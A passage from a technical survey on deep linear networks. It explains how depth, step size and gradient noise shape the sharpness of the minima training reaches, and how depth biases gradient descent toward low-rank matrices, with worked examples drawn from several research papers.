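The ratio Λ/λ in the bound partly reflects a real gap in sharpness between the minimum that gradient flow reaches and the flattest one. In the earlier example, two uncorrelated inputs have mean squares 1 and 10, and the target equals the first input. Starting from vanishingly small weights, gradient flow gives the two layers of a two-layer network equal norms, so it ends with first-layer weights of 1 and 0 and a second-layer weight of 1. The sharpness there is 20, which is the curvature with respect to the first-layer weight on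 the second input. Changing the second-layer weight to 1/√3 and the first-layer weight on the first input to √3 would preserve the fit and reduce the sharpness to about 6.7, so gradient flow ends at a minimum at least three times as sharp as the flattest.

Adding layers closes this gap. In the same example, the balanced solution has a sharpness of 20 with up to ten layers. With ten or more, its sharpness is 2L, the lowest possible value at those depths.

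### Starting near the identity

Many practical networks are residual, meaning that each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. The linear version starts with

W_k = I + (s/√(Ld)) N_k,

where I is the identity matrix, d is the width, s sets the amount of noise and N_k has independent standard normal entries. The factor 1/√L keeps the noise in the product from exploding or dying out as layers are added. A fixed vector p turns the final d numbers into one output.

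These layers are far from rank one, so Marion and Chizat use a different argument. They show that, with high probability in wide and deep enough networks, each layer moves by at most a constant divided by L. All singular values of the products of the first k layers, and of the last k, therefore stay between two positive constants that do not depend on depth. Each layer adds a bounded amount of curvature, so the total is of order L. The final sharpness is at most C(Λ/λ) times the lowest, where C depends only on s.

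The constants in the proof greatly weaken this guarantee. C always exceeds 4,000, and the theorem also requires the starting loss to be close to its minimum. On white data, these constants require the distance between the starting end-to-end vector and w* to be at most four millionths of the length of p, so the network has almost nothing left to learn.

Their experiments support the conclusion far outside that range. They drew p and w* independently as vectors of length 1, with p random, so most networks started far from the target. The final sharpness depended on the step size and the starting scale in much the same way as for ordinary random weights.

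### Why a small start has to sharpen

A network that starts with small weights must become sharper to reach a minimum, because every minimum has a sharpness of at least 2La|w*|^(2−2/L), where a is the mean square of the inputs along w*. For example, with a = 1, a target of 1 and three weights that start at 0.1 and end at 1, the sharpness rises from 0.2 to 6. With ten layers, it rises from nearly 0 to 20.

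Marion and Chizat present this as an example of sharpening during training, though they do not prove that the rise is steady. They also write that the starting sharpness can be made arbitrarily small, which holds for three or more layers. With two weights, the Hessian at the origin has an eigenvalue of 2, so the sharpness only doubles as it rises to 4.

The sharpness rises because the weights start small. If both weights of the two-layer network start at 3, gradient flow instead lowers the sharpness from 52 to 4.

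### Predicting the final sharpness from the data

Yoo and colleagues study a network with one neuron per layer, which computes

f(x) = v_{L−1} ... v_1 (u · x),

where u is the vector of first-layer weights and each v is a single number. It is simple enough to give both lower and upper bounds on the final sharpness before any training takes place.

The bounds depend on the difficulty of the dataset. Put the N training inputs into a matrix X with one example per row, and let σ_1, σ_2, ... now stand for its singular values, largest first. Let d_i be the component of the list of labels along the i-th left singular vector. Then

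Q = d_1²/σ_1² + d_2²/σ_2² + ...

Each d_i/σ_i is the coefficient that the network must learn along one direction of the inputs, so Q is the squared length of w*. A dataset is difficult in this sense when its labels depend on directions in which the inputs hardly vary.

Suppose that the layers start balanced, which here means that u and all the v have the same length (counting only the part of u that affects predictions on the training inputs). Gradient flow preserves this. Write Y for the mean squared label and Y_1 for the part of it that comes from d_1, and assume that the network can fit the labels exactly. After doubling, to remove the half in their loss, the bounds are

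2[ΛQ^(1−1/L) + (L−1) Y_1 Q^(−1/L)] ≤ final sharpness ≤ 2[ΛQ^(1−1/L) + (L−1) Y Q^(−1/L)].

Yoo and colleagues evaluated both terms on photographs of cats and dogs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with labels of 1 and −1. For networks of two to five layers, the term with Λ was far larger, so they used it alone to predict the final sharpness. They then trained fully connected networks with layers wider than one neuron, starting from standard random weights, which are not balanced. Across random subsets of 300 photographs, the prediction had a correlation of 0.99 with the final sharpness of a five-layer linear network, although the absolute values did not match exactly. In one nonlinear case the correlation was 0.81.

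They also remark that added depth raises the sharpness if Q is above 1 and lowers it if Q is below 1. The claim for Q above 1 follows from the bounds, since both terms grow with L. For Q below 1, they overlook the factor L − 1. The term with Λ shrinks with depth, but only from Λ√Q at two layers towards ΛQ, while the other term eventually grows in proportion to L.

Their averages for subsets of 100 photographs (Q = 0.22 and Λ about 780) show how much this matters. The lower limits in the table use the larger of the Λ term and Marion and Chizat's floor. The last row gives the exact sharpness for white data with the same Q.

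| | L = 2 | L = 5 | L = 17 | L = 100 | L = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, at least | 730 | 463 | 374 | 347 | 803 |
| Photographs, at most | 734 | 474 | 409 | 549 | 1,145 |
| White data | 1.9 | 3.0 | 8.2 | 45 | 177 |

For the photographs, the remark holds at every depth Yoo and colleagues tested, and their trained networks became flatter with depth on subsets of 100. But the upper limit on sharpness starts to rise after 17 layers, and at 400 layers the network is certainly sharper than at two. On white data, sharpness rises from two layers on, even though Q is the same. A small Q therefore makes deeper networks flatter only when the inputs vary much more in some direction than along w*, and only up to a certain depth.

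### How far from flattest on real images

The upper bound also limits how far a balanced solution can be from the flattest. Since Y equals aQ, dividing the bound by Marion and Chizat's floor gives

final sharpness / lowest sharpness ≤ 1 + (Λ/a − 1)/L.

This tends to 1 as layers are added, whatever the data, but it may take very many layers. The averages that Yoo and colleagues report for subsets of 1,000 photographs imply that Λ/a is about 35,000.

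With two layers, the gap on these data really is large. Every minimum satisfies

sharpness ≤ 2(Λv² + Y/v²),

and v can take any nonzero value if u changes to compensate. A balanced network has v² = √Q, or about 6.7, and a sharpness of about 10,500. At v² = 0.036 the bound is only 112. Gradient flow from a balanced start thus ends at a minimum more than ninety times as sharp as another that fits the labels equally well. To reach the flatter one, it would have to start with |u|² − v² at about 1,250, because it conserves this difference.

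Each photograph is described by 3,072 numbers, and these subsets contain fewer photographs than that, so the problem is underdetermined and different minima can give different predictions on new photographs. As in any underdetermined regression, flatness alone does not determine which minimum is better. Here, gradient flow never changes the part of u perpendicular to all the training inputs, and that part has no effect on the sharpness at a minimum.

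## How do large steps and gradient noise change the sharpness reached?

Gradient flow preserves any imbalance between the layers, so it can end at a minimum far sharper than the flattest. Practical training takes finite steps and usually estimates the gradient from small random batches of examples. Large steps make sharp minima unstable, which moves the weights towards flatter ones. Gradient noise also moves the weights towards flat minima if all outputs are equally noisy, but it can move them towards sharp ones if some outputs are much noisier than others.

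### The largest step that can converge

Gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η, and on white data no minimum has a sharpness below 2Lσ^(2−2/L), where σ is the largest singular value of the target. It can therefore converge only if

η ≤ 1 / (L σ^(2−2/L)).

The limit depends on depth as follows:

| Target σ | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 4 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.0082 |
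| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 7.9 | 6.3 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that deeper networks become unstable at smaller step sizes. They checked the formula with a target of σ = 0.5, for which the step-size limit falls with each layer added after the second, but for a target of 0.1 the limit rises until the fifth layer.

Marion and Chizat tested the step-size limit on regression with one output, where it is about 1/(L a |w*|^(2−2/L)). In their ten-layer networks, |w*| was 1 and the inputs were nearly white, so the predicted limit was close to 0.1. Training succeeded below a critical step size and failed above it. This critical value did not depend on the size of the initial weights, although some runs with large ones diverged. Many runs succeeded even though their initial sharpness was far above 2/η. When Marion and Chizat varied the depth of networks initialised near the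 identity, the critical step size matched the formula at each depth.

They describe this dependence of the step size on depth as "constant over depth". The phrase agrees with their formula if it means a constant divided by the depth. If it means that the step is the same at every depth, it is true only for a different choice of trainable weights. Suppose that each layer is

W_k = I + V_k/√L

and that gradient descent adjusts V_k instead of W_k. Changing V_k by some amount changes W_k by only 1/√L of it, so every second derivative of the loss is divided by L. The lowest sharpness becomes 2σ^(2−2/L) and the largest step 1/σ^(2−2/L), which is 1 at every depth for a target of 1. With a factor of 1/L in place of 1/√L, the largest step would grow in proportion to L. Marion and Chizat put the factor 1/√L only on the random part of the starting weights and train W_k directly, so their limit does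 shrink with depth.

The 1/√L factor also matters in practical residual networks. *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) reports that in convolutional networks without this factor on their residual branches, sharpness at the start of training grew with depth, and the best step size for a shallow network was not the best for a deep one. Raising the step size gradually at the start of training reduced the problem.

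### How oscillation leads to a flatter minimum

Below the limit, some minima are stable and others are too sharp to be stable. If gradient flow would end at one that is too sharp, gradient descent has to end up elsewhere.

On a quadratic whose curvature exceeds 2/η, oscillations grow forever. In a network they often stop growing, because the curvature changes along the valley of minima. Let x be the displacement across the valley, v the position along it and S(v) the sharpness at that position. Close to the valley floor the loss is about ½S(v)x², so one step of gradient descent gives

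x → (1 − ηS)x and v → v − ½ηS′(v)x².

When S exceeds 2/η, x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. According to the second equation, v then moves towards lower sharpness at a speed proportional to x². Eventually S drops below 2/η and the oscillation dies away. Damian, Nichani and Lee call this mechanism self-stabilisation. Marion and Chizat summarise Damian, Nichani and Lee's result as saying that, under suitable assumptions, gradient descent minimises the loss subject to the sharpness being at most 2/η.

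The two-weight network with loss (1 − w_2 w_1)² shows the mechanism. With η = 0.2, the sharpness limit is 10. Starting from w_1 = 2.3 and w_2 = 0.4, gradient flow would end at a sharpness of 11. Gradient descent from the same point overshoots the valley at every step, and the error grows from 0.08 to about 0.43 over the first twelve steps. The error then shrinks, and the weights settle at a sharpness of about 8.9.

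In this example, nothing raises the sharpness again once the loss reaches zero. In ordinary networks, the loss is usually still far from its minimum, and progressive sharpening pushes the sharpness back up to 2/η, where the oscillations return. This cycle repeats many times and produces the edge of stability that Cohen and colleagues observed.

The limit on sharpness also explains why, in Marion and Chizat's experiments, larger starting weights stopped raising the final sharpness once it reached 2/η. For the two-weight network, gradient flow ends at a sharpness of 2√(D² + 4), where D is the starting value of w_2² − w_1². Gradient descent can settle at that minimum only if D² is at most 1/η² − 4. If D² is larger, gradient descent must first shrink the difference between w_2² and w_1².

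### Why finite steps balance the layers

With two weights, each finite step multiplies D by 1 − 4η²r², where r is the remaining error. With one weight per layer at any depth, the same calculation shows that a step multiplies the gap w_j² − w_k² between any two layers by

1 − 4η²r²q²,

where q is the product of the L − 2 remaining weights. The gap shrinks as long as 4η²r²q² is below 2.

With small steps the error vanishes before the gap has changed much, but when steps are large enough to cause oscillation, the error persists and the gap keeps shrinking. The gap shrinks more slowly in deeper networks. Near the largest stable step size, an error that is a fraction ρ of the target reduces the gap in a network of L layers by a fraction of about 4ρ²/L² per step. For an error of 20 per cent, that is 4 per cent per step with two layers and 0.16 per cent with ten.

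Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-weight network and a target of 5. In the loss convention used here, the largest stable step is 0.1. At a step of 0.09985, the weights oscillated and then settled at an unbalanced minimum, where the gap stopped shrinking. At 0.1005, no minimum was stable, so the weights kept oscillating and the gap went to zero.

### Training above the limit

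When η exceeds 1/(Lσ^(2−2/L)), even the flattest minimum is unstable and self-stabilisation has nowhere flatter to move the weights. The loss may still stay bounded. Chen and Bruna (2023), in *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates*, prove that a function f of one variable allows a cycle between two points at step sizes slightly above 2/f″ if, at the minimum, f‴ is not zero and

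3(f‴)² > f″ f⁗.

A balanced two-weight network satisfies this inequality. Both weights equal the same value x, which follows gradient descent on ½(1 − x²)², and at x = 1 the two sides of the inequality are 432 and 48. A quadratic does not satisfy it because its third and higher derivatives are zero.

One step takes x to x(1 + 2η(1 − x²)), so the cycle can be found exactly. At η = 0.55, which is 10 per cent above the limit of 0.5, x alternates between about 0.81 and 1.12. The network's output for an input of 1 alternates between 0.66 and 1.25, and its sharpness between 2.0 and 5.5, on either side of 2/η = 3.6. Any small imbalance between the weights shrinks by a fifth with each cycle, so gradient descent hovers around the flattest minimum without reaching it. Lowering the step size at this point lets the weights settle at that minimum, as Ghosh and colleagues recommend.

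Ghosh and colleagues extend this picture to matrices. They consider white data and a target M whose nonzero singular values σ_1, σ_2, ... are all different. All layers are square. The last one starts at zero and the others at α times the identity, so the layers start unbalanced. After one step, the singular vectors of neighbouring layers line up with each other and with those of M, and they stay fixed from then on. Each singular value of M then has its own chain of L numbers, one from each layer, whose product must reach σ_i. The problem splits into separate one-weight-per-layer networks, each with its own limit

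η_i = 1 / (L σ_i^(2−2/L)).

They then prove that the gap between the last layer and the others shrinks for the i-th singular value if the step size lies in the window

η_i < η < √2 η_i

and the starting weights satisfy

α⁴ < ln(√2 η_i/η) σ_i^(4/L) / (L² 2^(2−3/L)).

For two layers, a target of 1 and a step size 10 per cent above the limit, α must be below about 0.46. The largest permitted α falls to zero at the upper end of the window. The proof guarantees that the gap shrinks on steps where the product is below its target σ_i, but allows the gap to stay the same on steps where the product overshoots. An oscillating product repeatedly falls below its target, so the gap still shrinks repeatedly. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that the condition on α is stricter than necessary, though in one three-layer experiment the layers did not become balanced from α = 0.5.

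Larger singular values have lower step-size limits, so they become unstable first as the step size grows. Ghosh and colleagues trained a three-layer network on a target with singular values 10, 9.5 and 9, whose limits are 0.0155, 0.0166 and 0.0178. With a step size between the first two limits, only the largest singular value of the end-to-end matrix kept oscillating. Between the second and third limits, the two largest did, and above the third limit, all three did. In the first range, the second singular value also oscillated for a while, because the layers were still unbalanced and the nearby minimum was sharper than the balanced one. The Hessian has other large eigenvalues, for changes that mix different singular vectors. In the theory, these cause no oscillation because the singular vectors are exactly aligned, so nothing pushes the weights in those directions.

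Ghosh and colleagues' theorem on these cycles covers steps up to 2√2 times the limit, but training follows them over only part of that range. In the balanced two-weight network, the two-step cycle attracts the weights only up to 1.24 times the limit. Beyond that, longer cycles appear, then chaos, and above twice the limit training diverges from almost every starting point. A two-step cycle still exists at these larger steps, but the weights move away from it. One of Ghosh and colleagues' plots shows a four-step cycle at about 1.3 times the limit.

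### When training never reaches the edge

A network that starts from small balanced weights on white data ends near the lowest possible sharpness. If that sharpness is below 2/η, oscillation never begins. Ghosh and colleagues use this to explain why Cohen and colleagues saw little sharpening in shallow networks and on simple tasks. Their own nonlinear experiments fit the explanation loosely. The sharpness of a two-layer network stayed below 2/η when it was trained on 100 or 200 photographs, but reached that threshold with more than 1,000. An image-generating network stayed flat while learning a smooth image and reached the threshold on an image with fine detail.

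Nonlinear networks also oscillate in similar directions to linear ones. Ghosh and colleagues found that when the loss jumped in four-layer ReLU networks, only the top singular values of the weight matrices jumped with it. A three-layer ReLU network without bias terms oscillated almost periodically. But nonlinear networks often have directions of negative curvature near the end of training, which can let the weights move from one valley to a flatter one, whereas a deep linear network above its step-size limit has no stable minimum to move to.

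### Starting points that diverge

With squared error, gradient descent at any fixed step size diverges if the weights start large enough, because the slope grows with the error. Training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is more stable because the loss's slope with respect to the network's outputs is bounded. Gan (2026), in *Global Stability and Loss Convergence in Matrix Factorization*, proves that for two-layer linear networks with such a loss, the weights stay bounded and the loss converges from every starting point if the step size is below a positive threshold. This threshold depends only on the loss function and the data, and the result requires the loss to have a finite minimum.

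The proof again relies on imbalance. For two single weights, each step multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²g², where g is the slope of the loss with respect to their product. If g is bounded, a small enough η keeps this factor between 0 and 1 wherever training starts. For matrices, the total imbalance can rise at some steps, so Gan adds correction terms to obtain a quantity that falls at every step. The result holds even if the loss rises and oscillates during training, but it does not determine how sharp the final solution is.

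### What noisy gradients minimise

Stochastic gradient descent replaces the average gradient with the gradient on a random batch of examples. Xu and colleagues start from earlier work showing that, for small steps, this method approximately minimises a modified loss:

average loss + (η/4) × average of |batch gradient|².

At a global minimum, the gradient averaged over all examples is zero, but the gradients of individual batches usually are not, because noisy labels make them point in different directions. The second term therefore favours minima where batch gradients vary least. If a network fits every label exactly, all the batch gradients are zero, so the term does not distinguish between such solutions.

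The best argument that noise favours flat minima comes from networks with one output. Suppose that the errors e that remain at a minimum are pure label noise, with mean zero and variance s² and independent of the inputs. The gradient of one example's loss is −2e∇f, where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights. Its average squared length is 4s² times the average of |∇f|². The Hessian trace is 2 times the same average, so

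average of |gradient|² = 2s² × Hessian trace.

Minimising the variation in the gradients is then the same as minimising the Hessian trace. The argument also holds for nonlinear networks whose output is smooth in the weights.

For two weights, the balancing formula shows the effect of gradient noise more directly. With one example per step, white inputs and noisy labels, the error never disappears, so noise, rather than oscillation, balances the layers. Each step reduces w_2² − w_1² by an average fraction of 4η²s². With η = 0.01 and s = 0.5, the gap halves in about 7,000 steps, and this number grows in proportion to the batch size. Unlike the oscillation in the previous examples, this balancing happens even at minima whose sharpness is well below the 2/η limit.

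Blanc and colleagues (2020) and Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), among others, proved results of this kind. Some of these results are for training that adds fresh noise to the labels at every step, so the effect continues even in networks that could fit the original labels exactly. Xu and colleagues point out that all of these proofs assume a single output.

### Why unequal noise favours sharp minima

With several outputs, the label noise has a covariance matrix, E, which records how noisy each output is and how the noise in different outputs is correlated. Xu and colleagues study deep linear networks whose labels are Mx plus noise that does not depend on x. With A_k and B_k again the products of the layers after and before layer k, and C the average of x x^T, the average squared gradient for single examples is

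4 × the sum over k of tr(A_k^T E A_k) tr(B_k C B_k^T).

The Hessian trace is twice the same sum with E replaced by the identity. If the noise is uncorrelated and equally strong in every output, E is a multiple of the identity, so the original sum is proportional to the trace. Stochastic gradient descent then selects a minimum with the lowest Hessian trace, but that minimum need not have the lowest sharpness.

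If the noise is unequal, weights that affect a quiet output contribute little to the variation in the gradients but just as much to the curvature. Take two layers, white inputs, two outputs and M equal to the identity. Let a_i be the last layer's weight for output i, so that the first layer's is 1/a_i, and let s_i² be the variance of that output's noise. The average squared gradient is proportional to

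2(s_1²a_1² + s_2²a_2²) + (s_1² + s_2²)(1/a_1² + 1/a_2²).

A large a_2 adds little to the penalty if s_2 is small, whereas the penalty on a large first-layer weight depends on the total noise of both outputs. The penalty is smallest when a_i⁴ = (s_1² + s_2²)/(2s_i²). With noise levels of 1 and 0.1, the last layer's weights become about 0.84 for the noisier output and 2.7 for the other. The Hessian trace is then 37, compared with 16 for the flattest solution, in which all the weights have size 1.

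For any depth, the problem turns into the earlier one of finding the lowest trace if the last layer is multiplied by E^(1/2). The solution is the flattest way to factor E^(1/2)M, with the last layer then multiplied by E^(−1/2) to recover M. This final step enlarges the weights of the quiet outputs. Write R for E^(1/2) M C^(1/2), |R| for the square root of R R^T, and N_R for the nuclear norm of R. After doubling, to remove the half in their loss, Xu and colleagues' formula is

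Hessian trace = 2(L−1) N_R^(1−2/L) (tr E · tr C)^(1/L) tr(E^(−1)|R|) + 2d_y N_R^(2−2/L) (tr C)^(1/L) (tr E)^(−(1−1/L)),

where d_y is the number of outputs. The first term comes from all the layers except the last, and contains the factor E^(−1) that becomes large when some output is quiet. The second comes from the last layer. When E is the identity, the two add up to the lowest possible trace. Multiplying all the noise by a constant changes nothing, so only its distribution over the outputs matters.

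For the example with two outputs, the formula gives these traces:

| Ratio of noise levels | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (flattest) | 16 | 24 | 80 |
| 10 to 1 | 37 | 63 | 234 |
| 100 to 1 | 291 | 516 | 1,968 |

Adding layers raises the values in every row but changes the gap between the rows much less. At a noise ratio of 100 to 1, the selected trace is 18 times the lowest with two layers and 25 times with ten. Xu and colleagues estimate that this multiple approaches the noise ratio in very deep networks, but their formula for the lowest trace gives about a quarter of that ratio. They also prove in general that the selected trace grows at least in proportion to the noise ratio and at most in proportion to its square. The sharpness has similar bounds if the noise, the target and the inputs share principal directions.

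Under gradient flow, the final sharpness depends on the starting weights, but the Hessian trace that stochastic gradient descent reaches does not. Whether stochastic gradient descent sharpens or flattens the network therefore depends on the starting trace. With d white inputs, d outputs and standard random weights, the trace starts at 2Ld² on average. If the noise is equal in all outputs, it ends at 2Ld² m^(2−2/L), where m is the mean singular value of M, so it rises during training if m is above 1 and falls if m is below 1. Doubling all the labels can make training sharpen a network that it would otherwise flatten.

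### Tests in linear and nonlinear networks

Xu and colleagues trained three-layer linear networks on the two-output example. With equal noise levels (10 and 10), the Hessian trace converged to the predicted minimum. With unequal levels (10 and 0.1), it kept rising until they switched from small random batches to ordinary gradient descent. This is good evidence that the random batches caused the rise, since the switch left the labels and the network unchanged.

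Xu and colleagues then tested nonlinear networks. Two-layer ReLU networks with four hidden neurons learned to imitate the noisy outputs of a network with 100. Larger ReLU networks learned to classify handwritten digits, with the noise ten times as strong for five of the digits as for the other five. Small recurrent networks and transformers (networks for processing sequences) also learned to imitate larger ones. In every case, unequal noise led to sharper solutions than equal noise, with both squared error and cross-entropy. The effect levelled off when the noise was very unequal, which they attribute to the very long training needed to reach the sharpest minima.

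These experiments support the direction of the effect, but not the formula for the trace, which applies only to linear networks. The networks that imitated larger ones were tiny, so some of their remaining error probably came from a lack of capacity instead of label noise. Xu and colleagues suggest that unequal noise might help explain sharpening in language models, because some words are much easier to predict than others, but they did not test this.

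Noisy labels can raise sharpness even without random batches. Marion and Chizat trained networks with a smooth version of the ReLU by ordinary gradient descent. When the labels were noiseless and the starting weights small, the final sharpness was close to their bounds for linear networks. When the labels were noisy, it reached 2/η at every step size η and starting scale they tried. They suspect that the networks were fitting the noise, which requires a more complicated function.

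The modified loss is valid only for small steps, so it cannot describe noise and the edge of stability together. Xu and colleagues think that very large steps might suppress the preference for sharp minima. The stability limit supports this, because gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum with sharpness above 2/η, even if unequal noise favours it.

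## How does depth change the matrix that gradient descent finds?

When the training data do not fully determine the end-to-end matrix, adding layers changes the function the network learns as well as the curvature of the loss around it. With small steps and small starting weights, a deeper network tends to fit the data with a matrix that has fewer large singular values, which helps if the true matrix has low rank. Most of the change comes from adding the second and third layers. No norm accounts for this preference in every case, although researchers first tried to describe it as minimising one.

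### Recovering a matrix from part of it

In matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a table, the known entries form the training set and the missing ones the test set. In matrix sensing, each observation is instead a weighted sum of the entries of a matrix W,

⟨A, W⟩ = Σ A_ij W_ij,

with known weights A. In both tasks the network fits the observations with W = W_L ... W_1, and its layers are wide enough for W to have any rank.

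Researchers assume that the true matrix has low rank. A d-by-d matrix of rank r has r(2d − r) degrees of freedom, so a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 has only 975, even though it has 10,000 entries. A training method biased toward low rank may therefore be able to recover the matrix from a fraction of its entries.

A single layer has no such preference in matrix completion. The loss does not depend on the missing entries, so gradient descent leaves them at their starting values. With two balanced layers, gradient flow moves the end-to-end matrix according to

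dW/dt = −(W W^T)^(1/2) G − G (W^T W)^(1/2),

where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W. G is still zero at every missing entry, but the matrices that multiply it mix its rows and columns, so the missing entries move too. *Depth Without the Magic* (2021) illustrates this with 11-by-11 matrices and describes it as what makes a bias towards low rank possible.

### How fast each singular value grows

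Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, derived an equation for each singular value of W in a balanced network of any depth. Let σ be one of these singular values, with singular vectors u and v, and let A_k and B_k again be the products of the layers after and before layer k. Gradient flow moves layer k at the rate −A_k^T G B_k^T, so the product rule gives

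dW/dt = −(A_1 A_1^T G B_1^T B_1 + ... + A_L A_L^T G B_L^T B_L).

In a balanced network, every layer amplifies this signal by σ^(1/L). There are L − k layers after layer k and k − 1 before it, so A_k A_k^T multiplies u by σ^(2(L−k)/L) and B_k^T B_k multiplies v by σ^(2(k−1)/L). The two exponents add up to 2 − 2/L whatever k is. Each of the L terms therefore contributes the same amount to u^T (dW/dt) v, which is the growth rate of σ, because u and v can turn but not change length. The result is

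dσ/dt = L σ^(2−2/L) × pull, where pull = −u^T G v.

The pull on a singular value σ is the rate at which the loss would fall if σ alone increased. The rate at which σ changes is this pull multiplied by a factor that depends on depth. With one layer the factor is 1, so the same pull changes a singular value at the same rate whatever its size. With two layers the factor is 2σ, and as the number of layers L grows very large it approaches Lσ². Depth therefore slows small singular values relative to large ones.

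For the largest singular value on white data, this factor is exactly half the lowest sharpness, because both come from summing the product's squared sensitivity to each layer. So if a signal grows faster as it gets larger, the loss also becomes more curved.

If two singular values start at 0.001 under constant pulls of 2 and 1, depth determines how large the second is when the first reaches 1. With one layer, the first grows twice as fast, so the second is at about 0.50. With two layers, growth is exponential, so the first grows by a factor of 1,000 and the second by only the square root of that, to about 0.032. With three layers, the equation implies that σ^(−1/3) falls at a constant speed equal to the pull. It starts at 10 for both values and falls by 9 for the first and 4.5 for the second, which leaves the second at 5.5^(−3), or about 0.0060.

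The table gives the second singular value when the first reaches 1. In the lower row, the pulls are equal but the first singular value starts larger than the second.

| | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 | L → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls 2 and 1, both start at 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.032 | 0.0060 | 0.0038 | 0.0020 |
| Equal pulls, starts at 0.002 and 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.035 | 0.0095 | 0.0020 |

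If the gradient pulls equally on two singular values that start at a ratio of 2 to 1, a network with two layers preserves that ratio, while one with three or more layers increases it. A third layer can therefore separate singular values that the data do not distinguish.

In this comparison, the end-to-end matrix starts at the same size at every depth. If each layer started at the same size at every depth instead, the end-to-end matrix would start much smaller in a deeper network, which would change the gaps again.

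### From growth rates to a solution

Constant pulls are a simplification, because in real training the pulls weaken as the network fits the data, and the singular vectors turn. If the data determine the whole matrix, the pull on a large singular value vanishes once the network has learned it, but the pull on a smaller one remains until the network has learned that too, so depth affects only the order of learning. If the data don't determine the whole matrix, learning the large singular value may also remove the error that was pulling on the small one, which then stays small.

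Suppose a 2-by-2 matrix W has to fit only one measurement, 2w_11 + w_22 = 2, and every layer of the network starts as a multiple of the identity, so that W starts at 0.001 times the identity. All the matrices stay diagonal, and w_11 and w_22 are the singular values of W. The pulls on both entries are proportional to the remaining error, so the pull on w_11 is always twice the pull on w_22. The singular values therefore grow almost as in the upper row of the table, even though the pulls weaken. They end at about 0.80 and 0.40 with one layer, 0.98 and 0.031 with two layers, and 0.997 and 0.0060 with three. All three networks fit the measurement, but the deeper ones find matrices closer to rank one.

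Arora and colleagues solved the general case of one measurement once the singular vectors have stopped rotating. With two layers, the singular value with the weaker pull grows as a power of the other. With three or more layers, it stays below a fixed limit however large the other becomes. In the example with pulls of 2 and 1, that limit is 0.008 for three layers. They also proved that the singular vectors of W can stop rotating only when they align with those of the gradient.

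Their experiments agreed with the equation. They trained networks of one, two and three layers on 2,000 entries of a random 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5, and on 10,000 film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, a table of 943 users and 1,682 films. Adding layers made singular values grow more slowly while they were small and faster once they were large, and the final matrices had a few large singular values and many small ones.

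### Does gradient descent minimise a norm?

Before this equation was known, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) conjectured that gradient descent on a two-layer network, with small steps and a start close enough to zero, converges to the matrix with the lowest nuclear norm among those that fit the data. Training would then be equivalent to a well-understood method of matrix recovery. They proved a version of the conjecture for symmetric measurement matrices A_i that commute (A_i A_j = A_j A_i).

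Arora and colleagues extended that theorem to every depth above two. In experiments, though, deeper networks recovered low-rank matrices from fewer entries, whereas networks of two, three and four layers should all find the same matrix if the theorem was representative. The single-measurement example suggests part of the explanation. As the starting size s of the end-to-end singular values shrinks to zero, networks with two and three layers both approach the solution with singular values 1 and 0, which has the lowest nuclear norm. But the unwanted singular value shrinks more slowly with two layers, like √s, than with three, where it is about 8s.

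The theorem also has a very narrow scope because it assumes that the measurement matrices commute. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, point out that at most d linearly independent d-by-d measurement matrices can commute, whereas even a rank-one matrix has 2d − 1 degrees of freedom. The assumption therefore fails whenever there are enough measurements to determine a low-rank matrix uniquely.

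Arora and colleagues used a set of diagonal measurements to rule out the idea that deeper networks minimise the sum of σ^p over all singular values, with a power p below 1 that falls as layers are added. This sum was a natural candidate for something closer to rank than the nuclear norm, since it approaches the rank as p approaches zero. Starting from multiples of the identity, gradient flow ends at the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1 and 0. Putting a small number ε in the two positions that link the first two rows and columns still fits the measurements, and changes the nonzero singular values from 1 and 1 to 1 + ε and 1 − ε. The nuclear norm stays at 2, but the sum of σ^p falls for every p between 0 and 1. Raising ε to 1 reduces the rank to one, so gradient flow from this start does not minimise rank either.

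They then tested the original conjecture on random 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. They measured rank by the effective rank, exp(−Σ ρ_i ln ρ_i), where ρ_i is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. With many observed entries, networks of every depth found the solution with the lowest nuclear norm, which was also the true matrix. With fewer entries, the networks found solutions with a higher nuclear norm but a lower effective rank than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution, and the difference was greater with three layers than with two.

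Those experiments could not rule out that even smaller starting weights would have led to the lowest nuclear norm. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, settled the question with a 2-by-2 matrix. The observed entries are w_12 = 1, w_21 = 1 and w_22 = 0, and only w_11 is missing. Every matrix that fits has determinant

w_11 × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1.

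With two or more balanced layers, a singular value slows down as it approaches zero and never crosses it. The determinant equals the product of the singular values up to sign, so it keeps its initial sign throughout training. If it starts positive, w_11 w_22 stays larger than w_12 w_21, and the network can never reach an exact solution. As the fit improves, w_12 w_21 approaches 1 and w_22 approaches 0, so w_11 must grow without limit.

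Every norm of the matrix therefore goes to infinity, while the effective rank falls towards 1. If the missing entry is x and the others fit exactly, the two singular values multiply to 1 and differ by |x|. At x = 0 both are 1, so the nuclear norm and the effective rank are both 2. At x = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.1, which gives a nuclear norm of 10.2 and an effective rank of 1.06. Minimising the nuclear norm would give x = 0, but gradient flow moves away from that value.

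For ordinary random starting weights, the determinant is positive with probability one half. Shrinking the weights does not change its sign, so starting closer to zero does not make the conjecture true. Razin and Cohen proved that the loss goes to zero for two layers that start at a multiple of the identity, and found the same experimentally at other depths.

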